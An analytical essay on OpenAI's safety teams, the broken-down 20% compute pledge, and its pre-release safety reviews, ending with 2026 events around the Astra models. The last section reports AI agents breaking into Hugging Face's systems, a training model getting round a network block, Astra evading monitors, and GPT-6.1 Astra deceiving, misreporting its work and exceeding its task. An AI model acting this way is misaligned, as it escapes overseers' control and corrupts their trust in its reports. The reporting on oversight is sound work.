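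In his best-known sentence, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Frontier labs are the companies building the most advanced AI models. He wrote that the rest of the world wasn't ready either, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He treated whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question, which would depend on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be.

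If Brundage was right that OpenAI's leaders agreed nobody was ready for AGI, that was a small achievement for an adviser, because AGI did not yet exist and admitting this committed the company to nothing. He wrote that he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps in readiness and what OpenAI needed to do about them. That advice is private, so nobody outside can check how much of it the company followed. Brundage also wrote that he could now do more about the world's readiness from outside the company, and he may have meant it. A sceptic might say he must also have concluded that nobody was acting on his advice, since an adviser in a field that changes every few months always has more to give.

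Brundage thought most people who could work at OpenAI should consider doing so, especially on safety and security, and he did not tell others to leave. He thought policy research was more often better done elsewhere, because outsiders can publish freely and governments discount industry warnings as hype. If that was already true in 2020, Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, had less reason to stay than the Anthropic founders who did technical research. It may not have been true then, because OpenAI was much smaller and less closely watched.

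Rosie Campbell's work overlapped with his. After moving from API safety to policy research, she worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility that AI systems might be sentient. In her farewell message, she told colleagues she was glad the company had supported this "neglected, slightly weird" research. But with Brundage gone and the AGI Readiness team dissolved, she no longer saw a place to continue it at OpenAI. Changes over the previous year and the loss of people who had shaped the company's culture had also unsettled her. She reminded her colleagues that the mission was not simply to build AGI, and asked them to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems they expected within the decade.

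### Where the people and projects went

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it and in the same month that Sutskever and Leike resigned. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the members more deeply into its research projects instead of keeping a separate unit, according to IBNS's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024). Altman and Brockman answered Leike's public criticism with a long statement saying that the path to AGI was uncertain and that OpenAI would keep working on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called the statement "ultimately vague".

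The explanation is reasonable on its face. A safety researcher who sits with the people building a model hears about decisions earlier than one in a separate department, and can fix a problem before it becomes an argument between teams. But a separate team has a leader who can bargain for staff and computing power, and an agenda that product deadlines do not set. Embedding suits work like InstructGPT, which improved existing models, but research on supervising models that don't exist yet has no product team to join.

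Later events at OpenAI do not support the company's explanation, though they can't settle the matter. Schulman took over Leike's role, The Decoder reported, and left for Anthropic within three months. Besides him and the three researchers from the weak-to-strong paper, Fortune's August list of departures included Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Some of them might have left even if the team had survived, because its two leaders had already gone.

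AGI Readiness closed in October 2024 in a more orderly way. Its economic research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, went to Chatterji, and OpenAI spread the remaining staff among other teams. The OpenAI spokesperson's statement that Meyer quoted praised Brundage's plan for independent research and gave no reason for closing the team. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* credited the team with developing OpenAI's five stages of AI progress. Brundage wrote only that the team had been fleshing out a framework of levels and that he hoped to publish a paper on it.

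Campbell's message is the best evidence of how that closure affected the work. Spreading staff among other teams keeps them employed, but as far as she could see, no other team wanted the research she had been doing. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had found places for the team's members, even though some of their research ended.

Brundage was handing some of his projects to Joshua Achiam, whom Altman had put in charge of a new Mission Alignment team in September 2024. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded that team too and moved its staff to other teams, while Achiam became chief futurist. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) relied on Platformer, so it adds little independent confirmation. Achiam's own blog post is better evidence. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a repost of a TechCrunch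 article, quotes him as saying that he would now support the mission by studying how the world will change in response to AI.

According to Platformer, the team's job was to promote the mission, so its closure matters less than the end of Superalignment, except for the projects that had come from AGI Readiness. Achiam had left by August 2026, less than two years after Brundage began passing the work to him. The repost also makes the closure sound like the end of technical safety work, by calling the group OpenAI's "Alignment team" and describing it in terms taken from the company's alignment research.

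## The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team 20% of the company's compute, meaning time on the chips it uses to train and run AI models. Chips can't train the next model or answer customers' questions while they are running safety experiments. InstructGPT had taken little compute to train and had improved the product. Using a fifth of the company's compute on a problem that no customer had would have been a much bigger sacrifice, so whether OpenAI kept the promise is better evidence of the safety leaders' influence inside the company than a published paper.

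### The wording

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the promise twice. The opening paragraph dedicates 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured to date "to this effort", which most naturally means the new team and its four-year goal. Further down, the announcement sets aside the same 20%, to be used over four years, for the problem of aligning superintelligence. This wording is looser, because OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. Leike and Sutskever are the announcement's named authors, so the looser wording appeared under their names.

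Leike also cited the promise in interviews that summer. He told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that the new team might have about the most compute per person of any team. Leike said this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team. He said Superalignment might develop a method, and a team that was better at running things at large scale might then use much of the compute on it.

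Leike defined "secured" as everything OpenAI had access to at the time and everything it had put in purchase orders for. If, to use invented figures, the company was running 10,000 chips in July 2023 and had ordered another 10,000, a fifth of what it had secured would be 4,000 chips, or 40% of those it was running. Leike told Wiblin that the promise raised OpenAI's investment in alignment by a lot more than a factor of three. He had also posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

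But the promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not chips it would order in 2024 or later. This was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", leaving out the words "to date". Even Wiblin said in introducing his interview that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. He later asked Leike whether a fifth of the 2023 amount might end up small, since the company's compute was growing every year. Leike didn't deny it, but said the right comparison was with what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment, not with what it spent on making models more capable.

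### Why the team wanted so many chips

The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then have it do most of the research. Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which would let the same number of people get a hundred or a thousand times as much done. Once such a system worked, the pace of research would depend largely on how many copies the team had the computing power to run.

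The team also had uses for compute before then. One was scalable oversight, in which AI assistants help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, for instance by pointing out a bug in a long program. More compute allows more checking. Another was automated interpretability, in which one model tries to explain what the parts of another model do. Doing that for every part of a large model takes many chips. The team also planned to deliberately train misaligned models, which OpenAI could never sell, to find out whether its methods would catch them.

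However, Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale. A sensible schedule might therefore have started small and used most of the compute in its last year or two, so a small allotment in 2023 and early 2024 does not prove bad faith.

OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it owned or had ordered in 2023, but the plan would need the most around 2026 or 2027, when the 2023 chips would probably be a small part of the total. Leike was "pretty confident" that the company would give him more if he had a good plan for using it. The team's later supply would therefore depend on persuading executives, which is hard to guarantee in advance.

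### What 20% could mean

In his Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Jeremy Kahn (2024) quoted a source who said OpenAI never clearly set out how to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and then most of the compute in the fourth.

These readings differ a great deal for a fast-growing company, as the invented figures in the table below show. C is the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The table assumes that all of it is running in the first year and that the company's fleet of chips then triples every year, to 3C, 9C and 27C. Each cell gives the share of that year's fleet used to align superintelligence.

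| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over the four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of C in every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of C in every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of C for three years, then 17% of C | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% of the whole fleet in every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the top row, researchers get a fifth of the 2023 chips for four years. In the next two, they get the equivalent of a fifth of those chips for one year, spread over four. The bottom row, which a casual reader of the news in 2023 might have expected, is ten times as much as the top row and forty times as much as each of the middle two. The phrase "secured to date" fits every row except the bottom one.

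The gap depends on how fast the fleet grows. If it only doubled each year, 20% of C a year would still be only 2.5% of the fleet in the fourth year, and a little over 5% of all the compute across the period. Either way, the promise was for a fixed amount of compute, though it sounded like a fixed share of the company's effort, and it would matter less as OpenAI grew.

The four years end in July 2027. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute to the last year, it could have given the team almost nothing until mid-2026 without breaking its promise. That made the pledge a poor bargaining tool, since a researcher whose request was refused in February 2024, for example, could not show that the refusal broke the promise. OpenAI could have avoided this by promising a number of chip-hours per quarter and publishing what it delivered.

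### Fortune's report

According to Kahn, each OpenAI team has a regular compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers with a new project can ask for "flex" compute, which is extra time on the company's graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that AI models run on. Flex matters for research because it is hard to predict when an experiment will work. A team whose small experiment works in the third week of a quarter may want ten times as many chips the next week, when the next budget could be two months away.

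About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work spoke to Kahn anonymously. They said that the team's regular budget was far smaller than the promised amount and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. All of them agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati answered Kahn's requests for comment. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish its paper on weak supervisors and strong models.

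Half a dozen well-placed sources is a lot for a team that had about 25 people at the end. People close to the team would have known whether managers were refusing its requests, but they may have known less about the company's total compute, which they would need to work out a percentage. They also had reason to resent OpenAI, which had just disbanded the team. But they took a risk by talking to Kahn, who reported that they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (company shares they had already earned).

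Kahn's headline, that OpenAI "never delivered" the compute, is stronger than his evidence supports. When the article appeared on 21 May 2024, ten and a half months of the four years had passed. If the promise meant 5% of C a year, the team was due only about 4.4% of C by then, so a company on schedule would also have delivered "nothing close to 20%". The sources' account describes a clear breach if the promise meant 20% every year, but it is inconclusive on the other readings, especially as Kahn gives no figure for what the team received.

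The refused flex requests are harder to excuse. If OpenAI intended to spend the compute slowly, it could have told the team so and given it a schedule, but according to Kahn's source it never did. OpenAI then disbanded the team with more than three years of the promise left. It could still have spent the compute through other teams, as the 2023 announcement allowed, but Superalignment was the group it set up to develop the methods.

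Other coverage from the same week adds little independent support. According to heise online's *AGI*, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI often turned down requests for a fraction of the promised compute. OODA Loop traced that claim to one person on the team, who could also have been one of Kahn's sources. Quartz repeated Kahn's findings.

Two former employees complained about resources under their own names. In his resignation posts, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He had worked at OpenAI for three years and used "we" when describing the team's task. He wanted Congress to regulate AI companies, but knowingly lying to Congress is a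 crime. Neither man put a number on the shortage or named the managers responsible. The claim that the team was short of compute therefore has named witnesses, but the size of the shortfall, the routine flex refusals and the roles of McGrew and Murati rest on Kahn's unnamed sources.

### Sutskever's standing

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said access to compute got worse after Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said the problems had been there from the start. The sources also said that, contrary to some reports, Sutskever did not keep leading the team remotely and had no access to its work after Thanksgiving. They said that in losing him, the team lost the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for compute.

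If the five are right, Sutskever's personal standing mattered more than the written promise. The promise did not change between October and December, and Leike was still there to invoke it, but the team got less. This suggests that a senior person on good terms with Altman could win something for safety, but that one quarrel at the top could undo it, even when the company had publicly committed to it.

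The lone dissenter's account implies that Sutskever had less influence than his titles suggested. He was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member, and he could cite the company's public promise. If he still couldn't get the compute released, a lack of seniority wasn't the team's problem, and someone of similar rank would probably have had the same trouble.

Both accounts could be partly true, if the team had trouble getting computing power from the start and more trouble that winter. All the sources agreed that the team never came close to 20%, so even at the height of his influence Sutskever had not secured the full amount. But he had little time to do so, because only about four and a half months passed between the announcement and the vote against Altman, enough for one or two rounds of quarterly budgets. Refusals could also have become more frequent without any executive changing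 their mind about safety, since a new team that is still hiring asks for less computing power than one with experiments under way.

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left, a title McGrew held by 2024. If Amodei had stayed in that job, the Superalignment team, or whatever existed in its place, might have taken its requests for computing power to him. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much say McGrew had in the refusals he passed on, and the job may have changed as the company grew. But a safety-minded executive who helps to allocate the chips is in a stronger position than a team leader who has been promised some of them. Sutskever's case can't show how much stronger, because he was the one asking for chips.

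### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI gave Kahn no comment and did not immediately respond to Quartz. But Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it had begun moving the team's work into its other research groups "weeks ago". By that account, the team was already being absorbed before Leike announced his resignation. Once its members had dispersed, it would also be harder to tell which compute counted towards the 20%.

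Altman and Brockman's public reply to Leike also suggested that OpenAI's priorities had changed. Kahn read it as a shift towards testing the models OpenAI was developing and away from theoretical work on how to make much more powerful ones safe. That shift is defensible, since tests of existing models can prevent harm now and may teach researchers something about later ones. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for the work it was now moving away from.

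Two months later, on 22 July, five senators wrote to Altman about the pledge, citing the original announcement and Kahn's article (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety", what steps it was taking and, if it would not honour the commitment, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Kwon wrote that the company had always meant the commitment for safety work across OpenAI, not for one team. He gave no compute figure for any team or year. Altman then posted about "at least 20%" for company-wide safety efforts, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access*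 (2024) reported.

| When | Who | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Compute secured to date | Aligning superintelligence |
| July 2024 | Five senators, in their question | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| July 2024 | Kwon | Compute secured by July 2023 | Safety work across the company |
| August 2024 | Altman | Computing resources | Safety efforts across the company |

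Kwon had a point about the team. Critics overstate the pledge when they describe it as 20% for the Superalignment team alone. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin the same thing within weeks.

But Kwon's answer also broadened the purpose of the 20% to AI safety in general. The 2023 announcement had promised it for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts on the safety of models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. The senators had written "research on AI safety" in their question, which made it easier for Kwon to agree to the broader promise.

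The broader purpose could let OpenAI keep the promise by doing little more than it would have done anyway. Suppose a company runs an automatic filter over every message its chatbot receives, to catch requests for help with crimes. The filter is safety work, and it uses more chips as the number of customers grows. Within a few years it might use the equivalent of a fifth of the company's 2023 compute, although the company would have needed the filter anyway and had not run any experiments on superintelligence. Nobody has shown that OpenAI counts its compute this way, but without a published method of counting, outsiders could not tell if it did.

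OpenAI probably gained something from the pledge before it had spent much on it. The announcement included links for research engineers and scientists to apply, and Wiblin told his listeners that Leike was leading what he believed was the best-resourced effort anywhere to align superintelligent AI. This would have been a fair exchange if the team had received the compute, but if most of it never came, the team's existence made OpenAI look more committed than it was, much as Thomson's doubters had done for the White House.

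### Compute at the Musk trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission, reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. The trial might have been a chance to question people under oath about the 20%, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported. Murati and Sutskever, who would have known how OpenAI divided its compute, both testified. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers cited their testimony to attack Altman's credibility.

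Rosie Campbell, a witness for Musk's side, gave the testimony closest to the subject. According to the Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without the kind of work her team and the Superalignment team had done. On cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The newspaper's account includes no question about the 20%.

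Her answer suits her own field better than Leike's. Policy research and much model testing can be done with few chips, but Leike's plan needed a great many. For a team like his, the commercial deals had an advantage, because 1% of 100,000 chips is five times as many as 20% of 1,000. That is a good reason for a safety researcher to prefer a rich company to a poor nonprofit, provided the company hands over the 1%. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was not decided on the compute pledge, which by its own terms runs until July 2027.

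## Safety reviews before a model is released

The computing power available to OpenAI's safety staff limited what they could study. Safety reviews give them influence over releases, because a bad result can delay a product.

### How a review can delay a launch

Testers first measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, for example whether it refuses to help with a cyberattack. A group of senior staff reads the results and recommends a launch, more tests or stronger safeguards. Executives accept or reject the recommendation, and directors may then review the decision. Testers can delay a launch by finding something alarming or needing more time, but they can't stop one themselves, and they may not be able to delay it if executives have already fixed the date.

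OpenAI has had three arrangements of this kind, partly at the same time.

| Arrangement | Began | What it does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board (DSB) | By 2023, perhaps earlier | OpenAI and Microsoft jointly review new models for major risks before release | Not public |
| Preparedness Framework | December 2023; version 2 in April 2025 | Sets danger thresholds, with a Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
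| Safety and Security Committee | May 2024 | Directors oversee the leadership's decisions | The full board |

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version, on 18 December 2023. The company used it to create the Safety Advisory Group and to limit the release or development of models based on their level of risk, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in AGORA, a catalogue of AI policies.

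The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. It must "halt further development" until it has worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs.

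The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments. When OpenAI announced the new version, it said the group's advice goes to the company's leadership "for final decisions", so executives can overrule the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

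Version 2 also gave executives more room. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. An adviser who asks for a delay has to expect to argue about what competitors are doing.

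### GPT-4 and the test in India

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 50 outside academics and experts spent six months trying to make it misbehave, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got it to propose a new nerve agent.

Most of the outside testers Sherwood News interviewed thought that OpenAI took safety seriously and had a robust process. OpenAI had chosen them, so they weren't a random sample, but they had seen the work up close. Much of the testing took place in 2022, before ChatGPT's success, and a six-month review fits the idea that safety leaders faced easier conditions in those years.

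Microsoft was meanwhile building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot on the unreleased model, but Microsoft went ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. So OpenAI could spend months testing GPT-4 before its own launch while its largest investor released the same technology to the public sooner.

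Daniel Kokotajlo described a worse case to the New York Times in June 2024, in an article that the NZ Herald republished. He said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the DSB's approval. He said the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch. He also complained that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

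Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. But a later report, which Windows Central summarised, describes the model in India as OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed that report's allegations.

Kokotajlo's account is second-hand on the main point, since he had no part in the approval. Shaw's is first-hand for the company but comes from someone whose job is to defend it. Even by Shaw's account, the DSB did not exist in its later form when Microsoft first launched a GPT-4 product, while by Kokotajlo's it existed and Microsoft ignored it without consequences. Neither account describes a body that could stop Microsoft, and seniority inside OpenAI would not obviously have helped, because nobody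 at OpenAI ran Bing.

### GPT-4 Turbo

The next dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. In autumn 2023 Sutskever wrote a memo to the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Mira is Mira Murati, and Jason is Jason Kwon, who later answered the senators about compute.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about that section under oath on 1 October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that every screenshot in it had come from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. When Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he answered, "I don't know." She also asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time, through second-hand knowledge, but realised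 in hindsight that he hadn't. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but no new facts that changed his view.

Sutskever's answers don't establish whether the DSB reviewed the model. He was recalling events from two years earlier, and Eddy had a strong motive to make the memo look careless. Murati, who supplied the evidence, was in a much better position to know.

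But the exchange does show that Sutskever, who had the most formal standing on safety, was far removed from the review. He relied on a colleague's screenshots to find out what had happened to the company's newest model. The quarrel also suggests that executives could argue about whether a model had to go to the DSB, since Kwon's opinion would hardly have mattered if review had been automatic.

### GPT-4o in nine days

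GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. Meyer reports nine days, citing sources familiar with the situation, and the two figures may cover different parts of the work. GPT-4's outside testers had roughly twenty times as long by either count.

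Windows Central, citing the Post's sources, reported that OpenAI had also sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests. A spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company had cut no corners. Futurism quoted a more critical insider in its headline, "We basically failed at the process."

The short review can reasonably be defended, because the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, and a short test isn't necessarily careless when nobody expects a dangerous result. The comparison with GPT-4 is also imperfect, because GPT-4 was a larger and less predictable advance. But the party invitations suggest that the launch date was set before the review. If testers had found a problem on day eight, they would have had almost no time to show that it was real and persuade executives to cancel a public launch.

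Meyer also reports that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the more eager commercial team. This fell to her because she oversaw both safety and products. One person who cares about both can strike a fair balance, but safety staff who lost an argument could appeal only to Altman and the board.

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee later that month, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned and as it began training a new flagship model. The committee looks partly like a response to the criticism, though OpenAI presented it as preparation for the new model.

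In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) OpenAI planned to publish. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that he said the company needed more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model the following month. No public scandal had forced the delay, so it is a small counterexample to the idea that OpenAI slows down only under pressure.

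### Astra and the pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the following weeks, OpenAI slowed down more visibly than ever before.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Stopped frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, and paused some training for two weeks | The attack |
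| 7 August | Paused work on Astra, its next model, that did not meet stricter security controls | Internal tests could not rule out the Critical cyber level |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached Critical | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra, with its advanced cyber skills limited to a few testers at first | Safeguards judged sufficient |
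| From 20 September | Stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training got round a network block |
| 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal alignment tests |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. The company wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over hacking.

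Astra took no part in the attack. OpenAI's own tests of the model led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, before anyone outside could have known. Staff ran the tests, the results crossed a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, and some of the work stopped, which is how the Preparedness Framework should work.

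Read literally, version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. The company could reply that it wrote stricter controls the same day, and that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical. Executives probably preferred this narrower reading, and they also decided which reading applied.

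Astra was on sale less than four weeks later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained why the company thought this was safe. Its staff had built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, adding bait to tempt a model to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra revealed less in its written reasoning than Sol and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. The UK's AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. On this evidence, the review delayed Astra and improved its safeguards but did not settle whether the model was safe.

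A new breach interrupted the recovery on 20 September. A model in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a flaw in a system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November policy statement.

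Days after that breach, which involved a different model, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, researchers had found during testing that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its assigned task without asking. It also did worse than the earlier version in two safety evaluations, which Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* could not identify. The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

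Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal why the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The new model gave up less easily on hard tasks, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

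Version 2 of the framework puts deception on a secondary list, under "undermining safeguards", rather than among the three dangers with fixed thresholds. The safeguards for a High or Critical model have to withstand it. Jain's team could therefore cite the framework in its argument, but no threshold forced a decision. Someone had to judge that GPT-6.1 was not good enough, so its shelving is better evidence of staff influence than the August pause. But customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, so safety and commercial interests were aligned, as they had been with InstructGPT.

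### Staff influence or public pressure

OpenAI has said little about who made these decisions. Its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September use "we" throughout, and none credits the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee or any named person with ordering a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman publicly defended the August pause by saying "we always said we would take action". Under the framework, the leadership made the final decision in any case. Jain spoke publicly for OpenAI about GPT-6.1, which suggests that the safety team's verdict mattered but doesn't show that Jain made the decision.

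There is a good case that OpenAI acted mainly because of public pressure. Its two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered all training and testing with tools before then, so anyone who wanted wider monitoring had not yet got it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another attack could have ruined the sale. The safety teams had even lost some independence that July, when they began reporting to the head of research and safety.

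The case for staff influence rests on the decisions that public events don't explain. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that Astra might be Critical or that GPT-6.1 misreported its work. A company that wanted only to look careful could have released GPT-6.1 with a reassuring system card. In mid-August, Anthropic was insisting that its own measures made a slowdown unnecessary. OpenAI was then the more cautious of the two in public, though it had also just had the worse accident.

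OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, before the attack, and released it with extra safeguards and no announced pause. Astra crossed the next threshold, Critical, after the attack, and OpenAI paused. This is only weak evidence that the attack caused the pause, because the rules for Critical are stricter and a company that simply followed its own framework would also have paused. Separating the two explanations would require a Critical model in a year without such an attack.

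The people on duty did gain the power to pause activity themselves, whereas in 2024 safety staff had to persuade an executive to stop something. Under the August rules, OpenAI's monitors page the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

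That rule worked poorly the first time it was used, in September. With an alarm after 15 minutes and half an hour to check it, the run should have ended within an hour, but it took more than twice that long. The engineers may have had trouble stopping it, or nobody may have wanted to. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. This solves the mechanical problem, but somebody still has to give the order.

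The framework also did more for safety staff than the compute pledge had. Both were public commitments from 2023, and by 2026 most of the people who had worked on them had left or changed jobs. But the pledge was too vague for anyone to prove a breach, whereas the cyber threshold described what a model would have to do, and OpenAI had tests for it. Staff who wrote a specific rule could still slow a model's release years after handing the work to others. OpenAI's leaders kept the right to interpret the rule, but ignoring it had become legally riskier than when GPT-4o came out. In May 2026 the company published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, which it described as based on the same framework (OpenAI, 2026).

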